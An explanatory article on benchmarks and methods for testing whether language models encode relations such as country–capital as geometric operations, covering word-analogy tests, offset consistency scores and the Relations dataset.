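# Benchmarks for testing whether language models encode relations geometrically

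## What would it mean for a model to encode a relation geometrically?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The capital of France is", such a model will usually complete this with "Paris", and given "The opposite of hot is", with "cold". Completions like these depend on relations, such as those between countries and their capitals, words and their opposites, or musicians and their instruments. Inside, the model has only vectors (long lists of numbers) and operations that turn one vector into another. Researchers have built datasets of relations to test whether models encode a relation as one simple geometric operation that is the same for every country or every word.

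These datasets consist of relation triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). They list many subject-object pairs for each relation because one pair is not enough to show that an operation works across subjects.

### How a model gets from France to Paris

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that many of these studies use, has 28 layers and vectors 4,096 numbers long. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. Some of the addition comes from attention heads (GPT-J has 16 per layer), which carry information from one token's position to another's, so that the state at the word "is" can come to depend on the word "France".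 The rest comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In symbols, the hidden state h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … ,

where m is the output of the feed-forward network and each a is the output of one head. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's most likely next word.

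Because all the hidden states have the same length, one can apply the unembedding to an intermediate state and see which word scores highest, a method called the logit lens. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used it on GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Their prompt gave one solved example, that the capital of France is Paris, and then asked for the capital of Poland. (Picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.) The top word was still "Poland" at layer 18, but a vector added by layer 19's feed-forward network changed it to "Warsaw" by the end of that layer.

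### Offset, affine map, trigger

Write s for the subject's vector and o for the object's. The simplest proposal is a constant offset:

o = s + b,

with the same b for every subject. It comes from work on word vectors, where *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gave the example Paris − France + Italy = Rome (king minus man plus woman is the famous one). The vector that Merullo and colleagues found at layer 19 looks like an offset inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They inserted it into nonsense prompts that mentioned a country but gave no hint that capitals were wanted, and "China" turned into "Beijing". It often failed, though: the right capital became the top word for 21.3% of countries.

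A more permissive proposal is an affine map:

o = Ws + b.

Here W is a matrix, so each number in Ws is a weighted sum of all the numbers in s. A matrix can rotate, stretch, flip or flatten the space. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this form on transformers, estimating W and b from the model's own derivatives. An offset is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged, so the best affine map always fits at least as well as the best offset. For GPT-J, an offset has 4,096 adjustable numbers, while an affine map has nearly 17 million. In d dimensions, an affine map can send almost any d + 1 subjects to any chosen objects, correct or not. A good fit to the examples used to estimate the map is therefore very weak evidence, and the test has to use subjects left out of the estimate.

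Unlike the others, the last proposal uses a vector to trigger a computation in the model's later layers, which produces the object. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) took a vector v from a model's activations on example prompts and added it to the hidden state h in a new prompt. The model then carried out the task from the examples. The vector is constant, like an offset, but adding it need not bring the subject's representation close to the object's. If G is everything the model computes after v is added, the claim is that G(h + v) yields the object.

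Antonyms show how the three differ. Suppose a model held hot as (1,1) and cold as (−1,1). The offset from hot to cold is (−2,0), and the offset back is (2,0). No single offset b can be both, and averaging the two, which is the usual way to estimate an offset, gives (0,0), which maps every word to itself. Todd and colleagues give the general argument that if s + b = o and o + b = s, then 2b = 0, so the two words have the same vector. The same problem arises in research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) points out that a system that represents relations as offsets can represent a symmetric relation such as marriage only by the zero vector, which pushes spouses' vectors together.

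The matrix diag(−1,1), which flips the sign of the first number and keeps the second, avoids this problem because it takes hot to cold and cold to hot. A matrix has enough freedom to fit two words easily, so we add tall = (1,2) and short = (−1,2) as a stronger test. The three pairs hot → cold, cold → hot and tall → short determine every entry of W and b, and the resulting map correctly predicts the fourth, short → tall.

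In the trigger case, suppose each state has a third number that acts as a switch, normally 0, and the later layers flip the sign of the first number whenever the switch is 1. Let v = (0,0,1). Adding v to hot gives (1,1,1), the later layers change the first number to −1, and the model outputs cold. Adding the same v to cold gives hot. The addition itself moves hot farther from cold, increasing the distance from 2 to √5, or about 2.24. The later layers produce the antonym by using one number in the state to determine what happens to another, which no affine map on the whole state can do.

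This suggests that one can tell an offset from a trigger by adding the vector in a very late layer. An offset should still work there because it only has to reach the unembedding, while a trigger should fail because the layers it would trigger have already run. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors lost nearly all effect in the late layers, and they contrast this with the vectors of Merullo and colleagues, which worked best there.

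The antonym argument assumes that "hot" has the same vector whether it is the question or the answer. This is true in a table of word vectors, but it may not be in a transformer. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, take the subject vector s from a middle layer and the object vector o from the last one. If the later layer held a mirror image of the earlier one, an offset could give antonyms in both directions. That would be an odd coincidence in a network whose layers all add to one running sum, but it is possible, so the argument is strict only for word vectors and strongly suggestive for transformers.

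Offsets and matrices also differ in how they handle subjects that share an object. France and Germany, for example, both have the euro as their currency. Suppose France is at (1,3), Germany at (2,3) and the euro at (0,3). An offset adds the same vector to both countries, so they stay the same distance apart and at most one can land on the euro. The matrix diag(0,1) sends both to (0,3) by setting the first coordinate to zero. In general, a matrix sends two subjects to the same point when it maps the difference between them to zero. The map then can't be reversed, because (0,3) could have come from either country.

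A language model does not need the two points to coincide. It only needs "euro" to get the top score from both, which may be possible even if the points are some distance apart. Many-to-one relations are therefore harder for an offset to encode, but not ruled out. The results from Merullo and colleagues are consistent with this. They looked at six further tasks, three of them many-to-one or many-to-many, and found the additive mechanism only in the one-to-one cases. In word vectors, too, whether an offset works depends on the relation. *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (2017) plots adjectives against their superlatives and finds roughly the constant shift that an offset requires. For part–whole pairs, it finds that an offset fails but a linear model still does quite well.

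### Relations as matrices before language models

The idea of representing a relation as a matrix predates these models. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000; journal version 2001) describes a system that jointly learned a vector for each concept and a matrix for each relation from triples alone. Its simplest example places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, so that "+3" becomes a rotation by 108 degrees. Training moved the product of the relation's matrix and the subject's vector towards the vector for the correct answer and away from the vectors for other concepts. If training had only reduced distances, the system could have shrunk every vector to zero.

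Their main test used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people, 12 relations such as father and aunt, and 112 triples. With three numbers representing each person, the system completed all 112 triples. When they held 12 triples out of training, it got those right too. It also identified both aunts of a boy called Colin when they withheld both facts about who his aunts were. A function gives only one output per input, so when there were two correct answers, the system's output fell between them. After training on all the data, the output for "Colin, aunt" was 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret, with the next closest person 3.06 away.

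With only two numbers per person and six relations that ignored sex, the system gave some people the same vector or vectors that were too close together. Christopher and his wife Penelope, who have the same children, nephews and nieces, got identical vectors, so the matrix for "spouse" takes Christopher to Penelope and equally to himself. Mix-ups like this and crowding among the other relatives caused 14 errors in 112 cases.

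Paccanaro and Hinton required the relations in this system to be linear, and the vectors were learned to fit that requirement. Hernandez and colleagues borrowed the name linear relational embedding, added the fixed vector b, and looked for such maps in language models that had already been trained. Those models learn only to predict text, with no requirement that relations be linear, so a linear map in one of them would be a finding about the model.

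### Reading, predicting, intervening

Suppose a researcher has the hidden state at "France" from some middle layer and wants to show that the model encodes the relation "capital" geometrically. The researcher might show three different things, which are easy to confuse.

The weakest sense is that the answer can be read from the state. To test this, one trains a probe, a small model that takes hidden states as input, and checks whether it outputs "Paris". Success shows that the information is present in some form, but not that the language model uses it, and a probe with enough training may have learned the capitals itself. Failure is not conclusive either, because the state may encode the information in different terms from those the probe was trained to predict. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite a model trained on moves in the board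 game Othello. Linear probes scored between 62% and 75% at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

Another test is whether a simple map predicts the model's own output, which may differ from the truth. If a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a map that reproduces the model should output Sydney, while a good probe trained on correct answers should output Canberra. Hernandez and colleagues call agreement with the model faithfulness. It is stronger evidence than reading because it concerns what the model does, but they note that it could still be "correlative rather than causal", since the map and the model might reach the same answer in different ways.

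Ruling that out requires an intervention. Hernandez and colleagues invert the affine map to calculate how the subject's state would have to change for the map to give a different object. They then make that change and let the model continue. A successful edit to the state for Miles Davis makes the model name the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet, so the model's later layers are responding to the feature that the map describes. For a trigger, intervention is the natural test from the start, because the hypothesis is about what adding a vector causes.

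This is part of a larger debate over the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of hidden states. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses, and Lee and colleagues argue that no version can be tested until someone specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. They also found that much of the literature assumes linearity to justify its tools, such as probes and methods that steer a model by adding vectors. Relation benchmarks test that assumption on cases where the right answers are known.

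The question also has practical interest. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, suggest that linearly encoded information may be easier for the rest of the network to use, and so may have more influence on behaviour. This is a conjecture, because their experiments measure geometry and not behaviour. Hernandez and colleagues report a more concrete result. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then left the sentence for the model to complete. The model ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases. When they applied the relation's affine map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54%.

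## What did word-analogy tests show, and what did they miss?

For years the standard test for constant offsets was the word analogy. In Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ?, for example, the right answer is Norway, because Norway is to Oslo as Greece is to Athens. The general form is a : a* :: b : b*, where each symbol stands for the vector of one word. (In this section, b is the vector of the third word, not a fixed offset.) If the relation is an offset, then adding a* − a to b should give b*.

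The sum hardly ever lands exactly on a word. The test therefore takes the word whose vector x has the highest value of

cos(x, a* − a + b),

where cos(x, y) is the dot product of x and y divided by the product of their lengths. This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, which set the pattern for later work, also skips the three words in the question when it searches for the answer, and accepts only the exact word on its list. Rejecting synonyms makes the test harder. Skipping the question's own words makes it far easier, as later work showed.

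### Google, MSR and BATS

The same paper introduced the Google set, named after the researchers' employer. They wrote lists of word pairs by hand for 14 relations, five semantic (such as capitals and currencies) and nine syntactic (such as plurals and past tenses), then joined pairs from the same list into questions. The list of 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. The whole set has 8,869 semantic questions and 10,675 syntactic ones. Skip-gram, one of the methods that became known as word2vec, learns a word's vector by using it to predict the words around it. It answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones, compared with 9% and 36% for vectors from an older recurrent network. Skip-gram's scores were impressive, since a random guess from a vocabulary of 82,000 words would almost never be right.

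The number of questions makes the set look broader than it is. *SubGram* (2018) counts only 313 distinct word pairs in the 10,675 syntactic questions, or about 35 per relation. Two of the five semantic categories test the same relation, between capitals and countries, and together they make up 56.72% of the semantic questions. The Microsoft Research (MSR) set is narrower still, covering only grammatical forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs.

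Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS, to correct this imbalance. It has four groups of ten relations:

- inflectional, such as student–students and strong–stronger
- derivational, such as life–lifeless and provide–provider
- lexicographic, such as sofa–couch, sea–water and up–down
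- encyclopedic, such as Athens–Greece, dog–bark and blood–red

Every relation in BATS has 50 pairs. Matching each pair with every other gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions per relation and 98,000 in all, though the paper reports 2,480 and 99,200. For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues left out words that WordNet, a dictionary database, lists under more than one part of speech. This avoids pairs like walk–walks in the Google set, where "walks" may be a verb or a plural noun. They kept ambiguous words in the semantic half because a list of animals with no second meaning would consist mostly of rare ones like the aardvark. They drew most of the lexicographic pairs from an earlier collection, SemEval-2012 Task 2. Where several answers are right, BATS accepts them all, so both "mammal" and "canine" are correct for "dog".

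GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from counts of which words occur near each other, scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. Only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%, and the lexicographic ones scored poorly despite the more generous marking. A typical mistake, from another set of count-based vectors, was to complete cherry : red :: potato : ? with "potatoes" instead of "brown". The vector for "potatoes" is very close to the one for "potato", and this kind of closeness matters for the right answers too.

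### A right answer for the wrong reason

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, uses debug : debugging :: scream : ? to show how the test can return the right answer even when the two pairs share no offset. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the vocabulary has five words, each with a two-dimensional vector. The offset from "debug" to "debugging" is (2,4) − (1,4) = (1,0), and adding it to "scream" gives (5,2). The last column shows how close each word is to that point.

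| Word | Vector | Cosine with (5,2) |
|---|---|---|
| scream (b) | (4,2) | 0.997 |
| screaming (b*) | (4,3) | 0.966 |
| kettle | (4,−1) | 0.811 |
| debugging (a*) | (2,4) | 0.747 |
| debug (a) | (1,4) | 0.585 |

The top word is "scream". The test excludes it, along with "debug" and "debugging", and so returns "screaming", which is correct. But the true offset from "scream" to "screaming" is (0,1), at right angles to the one we added. The test returns "screaming" because it is the nearest neighbour of "scream" (their cosine is 0.984, against 0.759 for "kettle") and the offset we added is too small to change that. Moving in the opposite direction, to (3,2), would also have returned "screaming".

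Real word vectors behave much like this. Linzen ran the Google questions on word2vec vectors and allowed the three input words as answers. The top word was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so at most about 2% of the answers were correct. Linzen concedes that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the words in the question, but a rule that a researcher builds into the solver is not evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

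The rule against returning input words can also exclude the correct answer. Researchers have used analogies such as man : doctor :: woman : ? to look for social bias in word vectors. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) points out that the unbiased answer may well be "doctor", which is one of the inputs.

### How much does the offset add?

To find out how well closeness alone would score, Linzen wrote simpler solvers that leave out part of the question. One returns the nearest neighbour of b, without using the first pair. Another returns a word close to both a* and b, without using a. He tried them on three sets of word2vec vectors, each trained with a different number of context words on either side of a word. With five words on either side, the full method scored 60% (with the input words barred as answers), compared with roughly 31% for the solver that leaves out a and 24% for the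 nearest neighbour of b.

The full test beat the simple solvers in every category, so the offset does contribute something, but the margin varied enormously. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time. A high score on plurals may therefore reflect only how close "bananas" is to "banana". The simple solvers did poorly on superlatives, so success there is much better evidence of a shared offset. Averages can also mislead. The vectors with the smallest context window had the lowest overall score, 53%, but offered the most evidence for consistent offsets because they had the largest lead over the simple solvers.

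Gladkova and colleagues found that either-or antonyms, such as "up" and "down", were the easiest of the ten lexicographic relations in BATS, with about a third correct on their count-based vectors. This is surprising because no single offset works in both directions. Close neighbours may also explain this result. Opposites occur in much the same contexts, so they tend to be close together, and once the test excludes "up" as an answer, its neighbour "down" is a likely one.

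Linzen also reversed every question. If an offset leads from Athens to Greece, the same offset with its sign changed leads back, so the test should do equally well in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. City-to-state questions dropped from 69% to 17% when reversed, plausibly because many cities share a state, so no single offset can lead from Illinois to each of its cities. But common capitals, where the relation is one-to-one, also fell, from 90% in the Google set's capital-to-country direction to 53% in the direction people usually quote, France to Paris. The categories that lost most were generally those in which the nearest-neighbour solver also lost most, with a correlation of 0.72. This suggests that the score depends on how crowded the neighbourhood of b is, as well as on the offset. The vector for a country has many close neighbours, including the vectors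 for other countries, and its capital need not be the closest.

### Measuring the offsets directly

In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) object that critics had conflated two claims: that the word-analogy test is bad, and that word vectors contain no consistent offsets. They agree with the first claim but rightly dispute the second.

Their argument begins with some algebra. Call the two offsets p = a* − a and q = b* − b. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the right answer is

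(b + p)·b* = b·b* + p·q + p·b.

Only p·q measures whether the two offsets agree. The first term, b·b*, measures how similar the two words of the second pair are, and it is by far the largest of the three in word2vec vectors. The last term does not depend on the answer.

The same algebra explains why b nearly always scores highest when the test allows it as an answer. For vectors of length 1, the right answer scores higher than b only if p·q is greater than 1 − b·b*, which equals half the squared length of q. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are of similar length. If p and q are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). This is very strict in 300 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a relation could have a real common direction and still fail the test.

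Fournier and colleagues therefore measured the offsets themselves. For a relation with N pairs, they scale every offset to length 1 and take the mean cosine between all pairs of offsets:

OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ oᵢ·oⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

The offset concentration score is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they point in unrelated directions. A high score by itself proves little about the relation. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, every line from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including lines between mismatched pairs such as France to Beijing and China to Paris.

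The pairing consistency score (PCS) addresses this by comparing true pairs with shuffled ones. It keeps the first word of each pair, reassigns the second words at random, and calculates the cosines between the resulting offsets. The score is the probability that a cosine between true offsets is higher than one between shuffled offsets (the area under the ROC curve), averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the true offsets are always more parallel than the shuffled ones. The results on word2vec vectors and BATS were as follows.

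| BATS group | Analogy test, inputs barred | Analogy test, inputs allowed | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection clearly has consistent offsets. They are far from parallel, since a cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, but pairs of random words gave 0.000, and the true offsets beat the shuffled ones 85% of the time. Derivation is a case where the analogy test was misleading. It scored lower than the encyclopedic group on the test but is much more consistent by PCS. The encyclopedic offsets are fairly parallel, but hardly more so than shuffled ones, and when Fournier and colleagues paired up words from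 mismatched encyclopedic categories, concentration rose to 0.260. So most of what the encyclopedic offsets have in common seems to be the difference between one class of words and another, and very little tells Paris from Beijing. (These are averages over ten relations, and capitals may do better than, say, animal shelters.)

The encyclopedic group in the table scored slightly higher when the input words were allowed as answers, even though allowing them should make the test harder. This can only happen if the right answer is sometimes one of the inputs, as in Bolivia : Spanish :: Peru : ?, where the answer is again Spanish. When two subjects share an object like this, no model can answer the question correctly if the inputs are barred.

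The choice of measure also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, which combines text statistics with a hand-built knowledge graph, scored 36.0% on inflection in the usual test, about half of word2vec's score, but had the highest PCS in all four groups. Fournier and colleagues conclude that researchers should drop the analogy test and report PCS instead. PCS is the better evidence that a common direction exists. It is weaker as evidence for o = s + b, because it ignores the lengths of the offsets and requires only that true pairs score higher than shuffled ones. A relation can have a PCS of 0.85 even if adding its average offset usually gives the wrong word.

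*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why word vectors have consistent offsets. It treats a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and assumes that each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. How often two words occur together, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor for each attribute, and its logarithm is a sum. Vectors fitted to that logarithm are an affine function of the attributes, so changing "male" to "female" adds the same vector whether or not the person is royal, and king − man + woman = queen holds exactly. The theory also explains why the analogy survives after deleting every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart from the data. Each attribute affects a word's co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, so losing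 a few pairs matters little.

This suggests that a relation should be an offset if it sets one attribute to a fixed value, as making a word feminine or plural does. Taking the opposite should not be an offset, because the direction of the change depends on the starting word. But the theory concerns vectors that summarise co-occurrence counts, so it gives no direct reason to expect offsets in the hidden states of a transformer, which the model uses to predict the next token.

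### From word vectors to hidden states

Fournier and colleagues included two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, in their comparison, but used only the models' tables of input vectors, which come before the first layer. The GPT-2 vectors had a PCS of 0.651 for inflection and 0.732 for derivation, and were close to chance for the two semantic groups. The BERT vectors scored higher on inflection (0.821) and lower on derivation (0.632).

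Results are worse at the final layer. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) took models' final hidden states for single words without context and ran the usual BATS test on them, excluding the input words as answers. Llama-2 answered 14.5% of the questions correctly, Llama-3 5.0% and Mistral 4.9%, compared with 34.8% for GloVe and 32.3% for word2vec. OpenAI's ada-002, which was built to produce vectors for comparing texts, reached 41.2%, so model size does not explain the low scores. The final state is probably a bad place to look for these relations, because a text-predicting model uses it to predict the next token, and what is likely to come after "Paris" has little to do with what Paris is.

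Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, looked at models' intermediate layers. (The theory is named for the parallelogram that the four words form when a* − a equals b* − b.) They first had six language models complete 846 analogies that people had completed in an earlier study, and 390 participants rated how well the completions preserved the relation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people did, mostly because people gave a long tail of weak answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, the models' advantage disappeared.

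Liu and colleagues then tested whether higher-rated analogies formed better parallelograms, measured by the cosine between the two offsets. They did in GloVe, with a regression coefficient of 0.193. For the four models with open weights, the researchers calculated the same cosine from residual-stream hidden states at every fourth layer. The coefficients for words in isolation were 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.041 for Qwen3-32B, 0.040 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.033 for Qwen3-235B, and they were even weaker when the words were placed inside the analogy. The models write analogies that form good parallelograms in GloVe, but there is little sign that their own hidden states represent those analogies as parallelograms.

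The coefficients pool all the sampled layers, so a strong effect in a few layers could disappear in the average. They also measure agreement with human ratings, not with the model's own answers. Even GloVe's correlation of 0.19 is modest, accounting for less than 4% of the variation in ratings. The rated analogies come from SemEval-2012 Task 2, the main source of the lexicographic part of BATS. Fournier and colleagues found almost no consistent offsets in that part for any set of vectors, so a test on capitals or verb forms might have come out differently. Models could also represent a relation without forming parallelograms. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined how models extract a relation from one pair and apply it to another, and concludes that they form abstract representations of relations as well as of the individual words.

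### Looking in the right subspace

Another possible reason for these weak results is that a hidden state encodes far more than a word's meaning. The state for "boat" may also encode that the word is English, is in lower case, starts with b and rhymes with "coat". If the offset for a relation occupies only some of the directions in the space, this other information adds noise to comparisons of whole vectors.

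Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this idea on Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. They relied on two types of attention head that they had identified in earlier work. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a word from earlier in the text, and token induction heads copy its exact form. What a head would copy from a hidden state depends on the product of two of its weight matrices, V, which reads from the state, and O, which writes the result back to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest heads of one type,

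L = Σ OV,

and multiplied every hidden state by L before doing the usual arithmetic. So the question became whether La* − La + Lb is closest to Lb*. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals, so that the model would take it as a place.

For capitals, accuracy was 47% with whole hidden states and 80% with states passed through the concept heads. The model itself does about as well as the latter when it names capitals after five examples in its prompt. Feucht and colleagues report on the project's web page that for verb forms such as code–coding, accuracy was about 30% with whole states and about 80% with states passed through the token heads. It makes sense that concept heads work better for meaning and token heads for spelling. Plural nouns worked in both subspaces, but plural verbs worked only in the token subspace.

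An arbitrary large matrix probably would not have helped, and L probably had not learned the answers. Feucht and colleagues repeated the test with the sum over all the model's attention heads, and for most tasks this did worse than the selected heads (three of the grammatical categories were exceptions). L comes from weights that the model uses to copy text, and no one fitted it to country–capital pairs. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, trained a transformation of GloVe vectors to produce better parallelograms. On word pairs kept out of training, it raised the rate at which the top prediction matched a human answer from 4.8% to 9.8%. Because the transformation was trained for that purpose, this result is weaker evidence that the structure was already in the vectors.

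The 80% here is not comparable with a score on the older tests, because the candidates were only the words in the task itself, whereas Gladkova and colleagues searched a vocabulary of about 300,000. The input words seem to have remained among the candidates, since Feucht and colleagues report that many wrong answers in the grammatical tasks were words from the question. That makes this a fairer test than the one Linzen criticised. The word "subspace" is also slightly loose, because the sum of 80 heads has full rank and so reweights the directions in the space without removing any. But when Feucht and colleagues cut L down to its 256 strongest directions out of 4,096, accuracy did not fall, so the arithmetic needs only a small part of the space.

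Only the matrix differed between the two conditions, while the model, words and arithmetic stayed the same, so looking at the whole space was much of the problem for capitals in Llama-2-7b. This also weakens the negative result from Liu and colleagues, who compared whole hidden states. Their four models may have parallelograms in a subspace that they did not isolate, but showing this would require the same experiment on those models.

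Multiplying by L does not help with every relation. It cannot help with antonyms, because offsets between the new vectors lead to the same contradiction as before, and Feucht and colleagues expected antonyms to fail for this reason. Many of the tasks they borrowed from Todd and colleagues also failed, including relations in which many subjects share an object and relations that may be too complicated to be captured by an offset, such as the one between a state and its national parks.

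Finding a subspace in which the words look orderly is not sufficient evidence either. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) searches for low-dimensional subspaces in six models and shows that question words, separators and answer words form distinct clusters in three well-chosen dimensions, for antonyms as well as capitals. But in word vectors, separate clusters produce parallel offsets even between wrongly matched pairs. The clusters show that the model distinguishes questions from answers. Showing that it also matches each country with its own capital would require a test like the shuffled pairs of Fournier and colleagues. The accuracy figures for the concept heads are better evidence of this matching, because an answer counts only if it is the right capital.

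None of these experiments intervenes on the model. In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, a vector turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium. Feucht and colleagues speculate that this vector works in the space that concept heads write to. If so, the model would be using the offset rather than just containing it, but nobody can tell that from the geometry of isolated words.

They found that Lo = Ls + c, where s and o stand for the subject and object, each relation has its own fixed vector c, and all semantic relations share the same matrix L. This is less restrictive than a plain offset but much more restrictive than an affine map with a separate matrix for each relation. Because L is shared, it is unlikely to fit any one relation by accident, so the 80% score for capitals is more convincing than the same score from a matrix estimated on capitals alone.

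## How is a relation dataset for language models built?

A relation dataset for language models needs word pairs, prompts, and rules for deciding which answers count. It needs prompts because a language model produces the second word of a pair, such as a country's capital, only when its input calls for it. A word-analogy dataset can be just a list of word pairs, because the test is arithmetic on a table of word vectors. The relation between countries and their capitals is a good example, since most of the datasets include it.

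### From a list of countries to a test

The first step is to choose the pairs. Hernandez and colleagues list 24 countries with their capitals in the collection now known as the Relations dataset. Todd and colleagues list 197, which they got by asking ChatGPT for a list of countries and then their capitals. Both collections give each subject a single object, which does not suit every country. South Africa has three capitals, and Bolivia's government sits in La Paz although its constitutional capital is Sucre. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues left both out when they added countries of their own in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026). Other relations have this problem for many of their subjects. Many fruits come in several colours, for example, but the Relations dataset records only one for each.

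The next step is to write a template, a sentence with a gap for the subject. One template for capitals is "The capital of {} is", where the braces mark the gap. A model might know the capital of France and still continue "The capital of France is" with "a" or "located". A longer template, such as "What is the capital of {}? It is the city of", makes those continuations less likely. Solved examples at the start of the prompt also help, because they show the model the form the answer should take. A finished prompt might have eight lines like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", followed by "The capital of France is".

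The examples and the test questions come from the same 24 countries, so Hernandez and colleagues have to split the list. In each trial, they draw eight countries at random, use them both as solved examples and as the subjects for estimating the affine map, and test on the other 16. They repeat this 24 times with different draws and average the results. With only 16 test countries, one answer changes a trial's score by more than six percentage points.

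Rohweder and colleagues use eight countries for the examples and another eight for the estimate. They then test on all 24 countries, including those 16, instead of only the remaining eight. This makes the score less coarse, but most of it comes from countries they have already used. Larger relations avoid this trade-off. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses 12 relations from the dataset, holds back 50 random triples from each for evaluation.

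The researchers then run the model on the test prompts and keep only the countries whose capitals it gets right, because a wrong answer gives the map no successful step from subject to object to approximate. Unusually, the filter removes nothing here, since GPT-J gets all 16 test countries right in every trial.

Because the filter removes every country the model gets wrong, the dataset can't be used to test whether a map reproduces the model's mistakes, as a faithful map should. For the remaining countries, the model's answer matches the true one, at least in its first token, so a map that agrees with the model is also correct.

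Scoring uses only the answer's first token because the affine map produces a single final hidden state, which the unembedding turns into scores for one token. "New Delhi" takes more than one token, so "New" counts as a correct answer for India. The 24 capitals all start with different tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so the first token is enough to tell them apart. This is less reliable for the dataset's 69 universities, which have only 37 different first tokens because many of their names begin with "University". Todd and colleagues also score the first token in their main experiments.

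### The Relations dataset

The Relations dataset applies this method to 47 relations in four categories. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) lists six fields for each relation: a name, templates, separate templates for prompts without examples, a category, a flag for symmetric relations, and the pairs.

| Category | Relations | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J gets right | Example |
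|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | Miles Davis → trumpet |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | banana → yellow |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | close → closed |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | doctor → man |

Hernandez and colleagues compiled 21 of the 47 relations by hand. They took six of the 26 factual relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the other 20 from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for research on editing the facts stored in a model.

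The factual relations cover people's parents, occupations and instruments, companies' headquarters and chief executives, and the locations of landmarks, as well as fictional subjects such as superheroes' enemies and Pokémon evolutions. The commonsense relations include the tool for a task and the phase of a substance. The linguistic relations are antonyms, comparatives, superlatives, past tenses, and the first and last letters of a word.

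The bias relations link, for example, names to religions or occupations to genders. An entry like (doctor, gender, man) is a stereotype, not a fact, so a "correct" answer means only that the model reproduces the association the researchers wrote down.

The relations range in size from 19 pairs (for presidents' birth years, among others) to 994 (for people's mothers). The seven largest contain 58% of the 11,089 pairs, while 22 of the 47 have 50 pairs or fewer. An average over relations gives the 19 pairs in the name–gender relation as much total weight as the 994 pairs in the mother relation.

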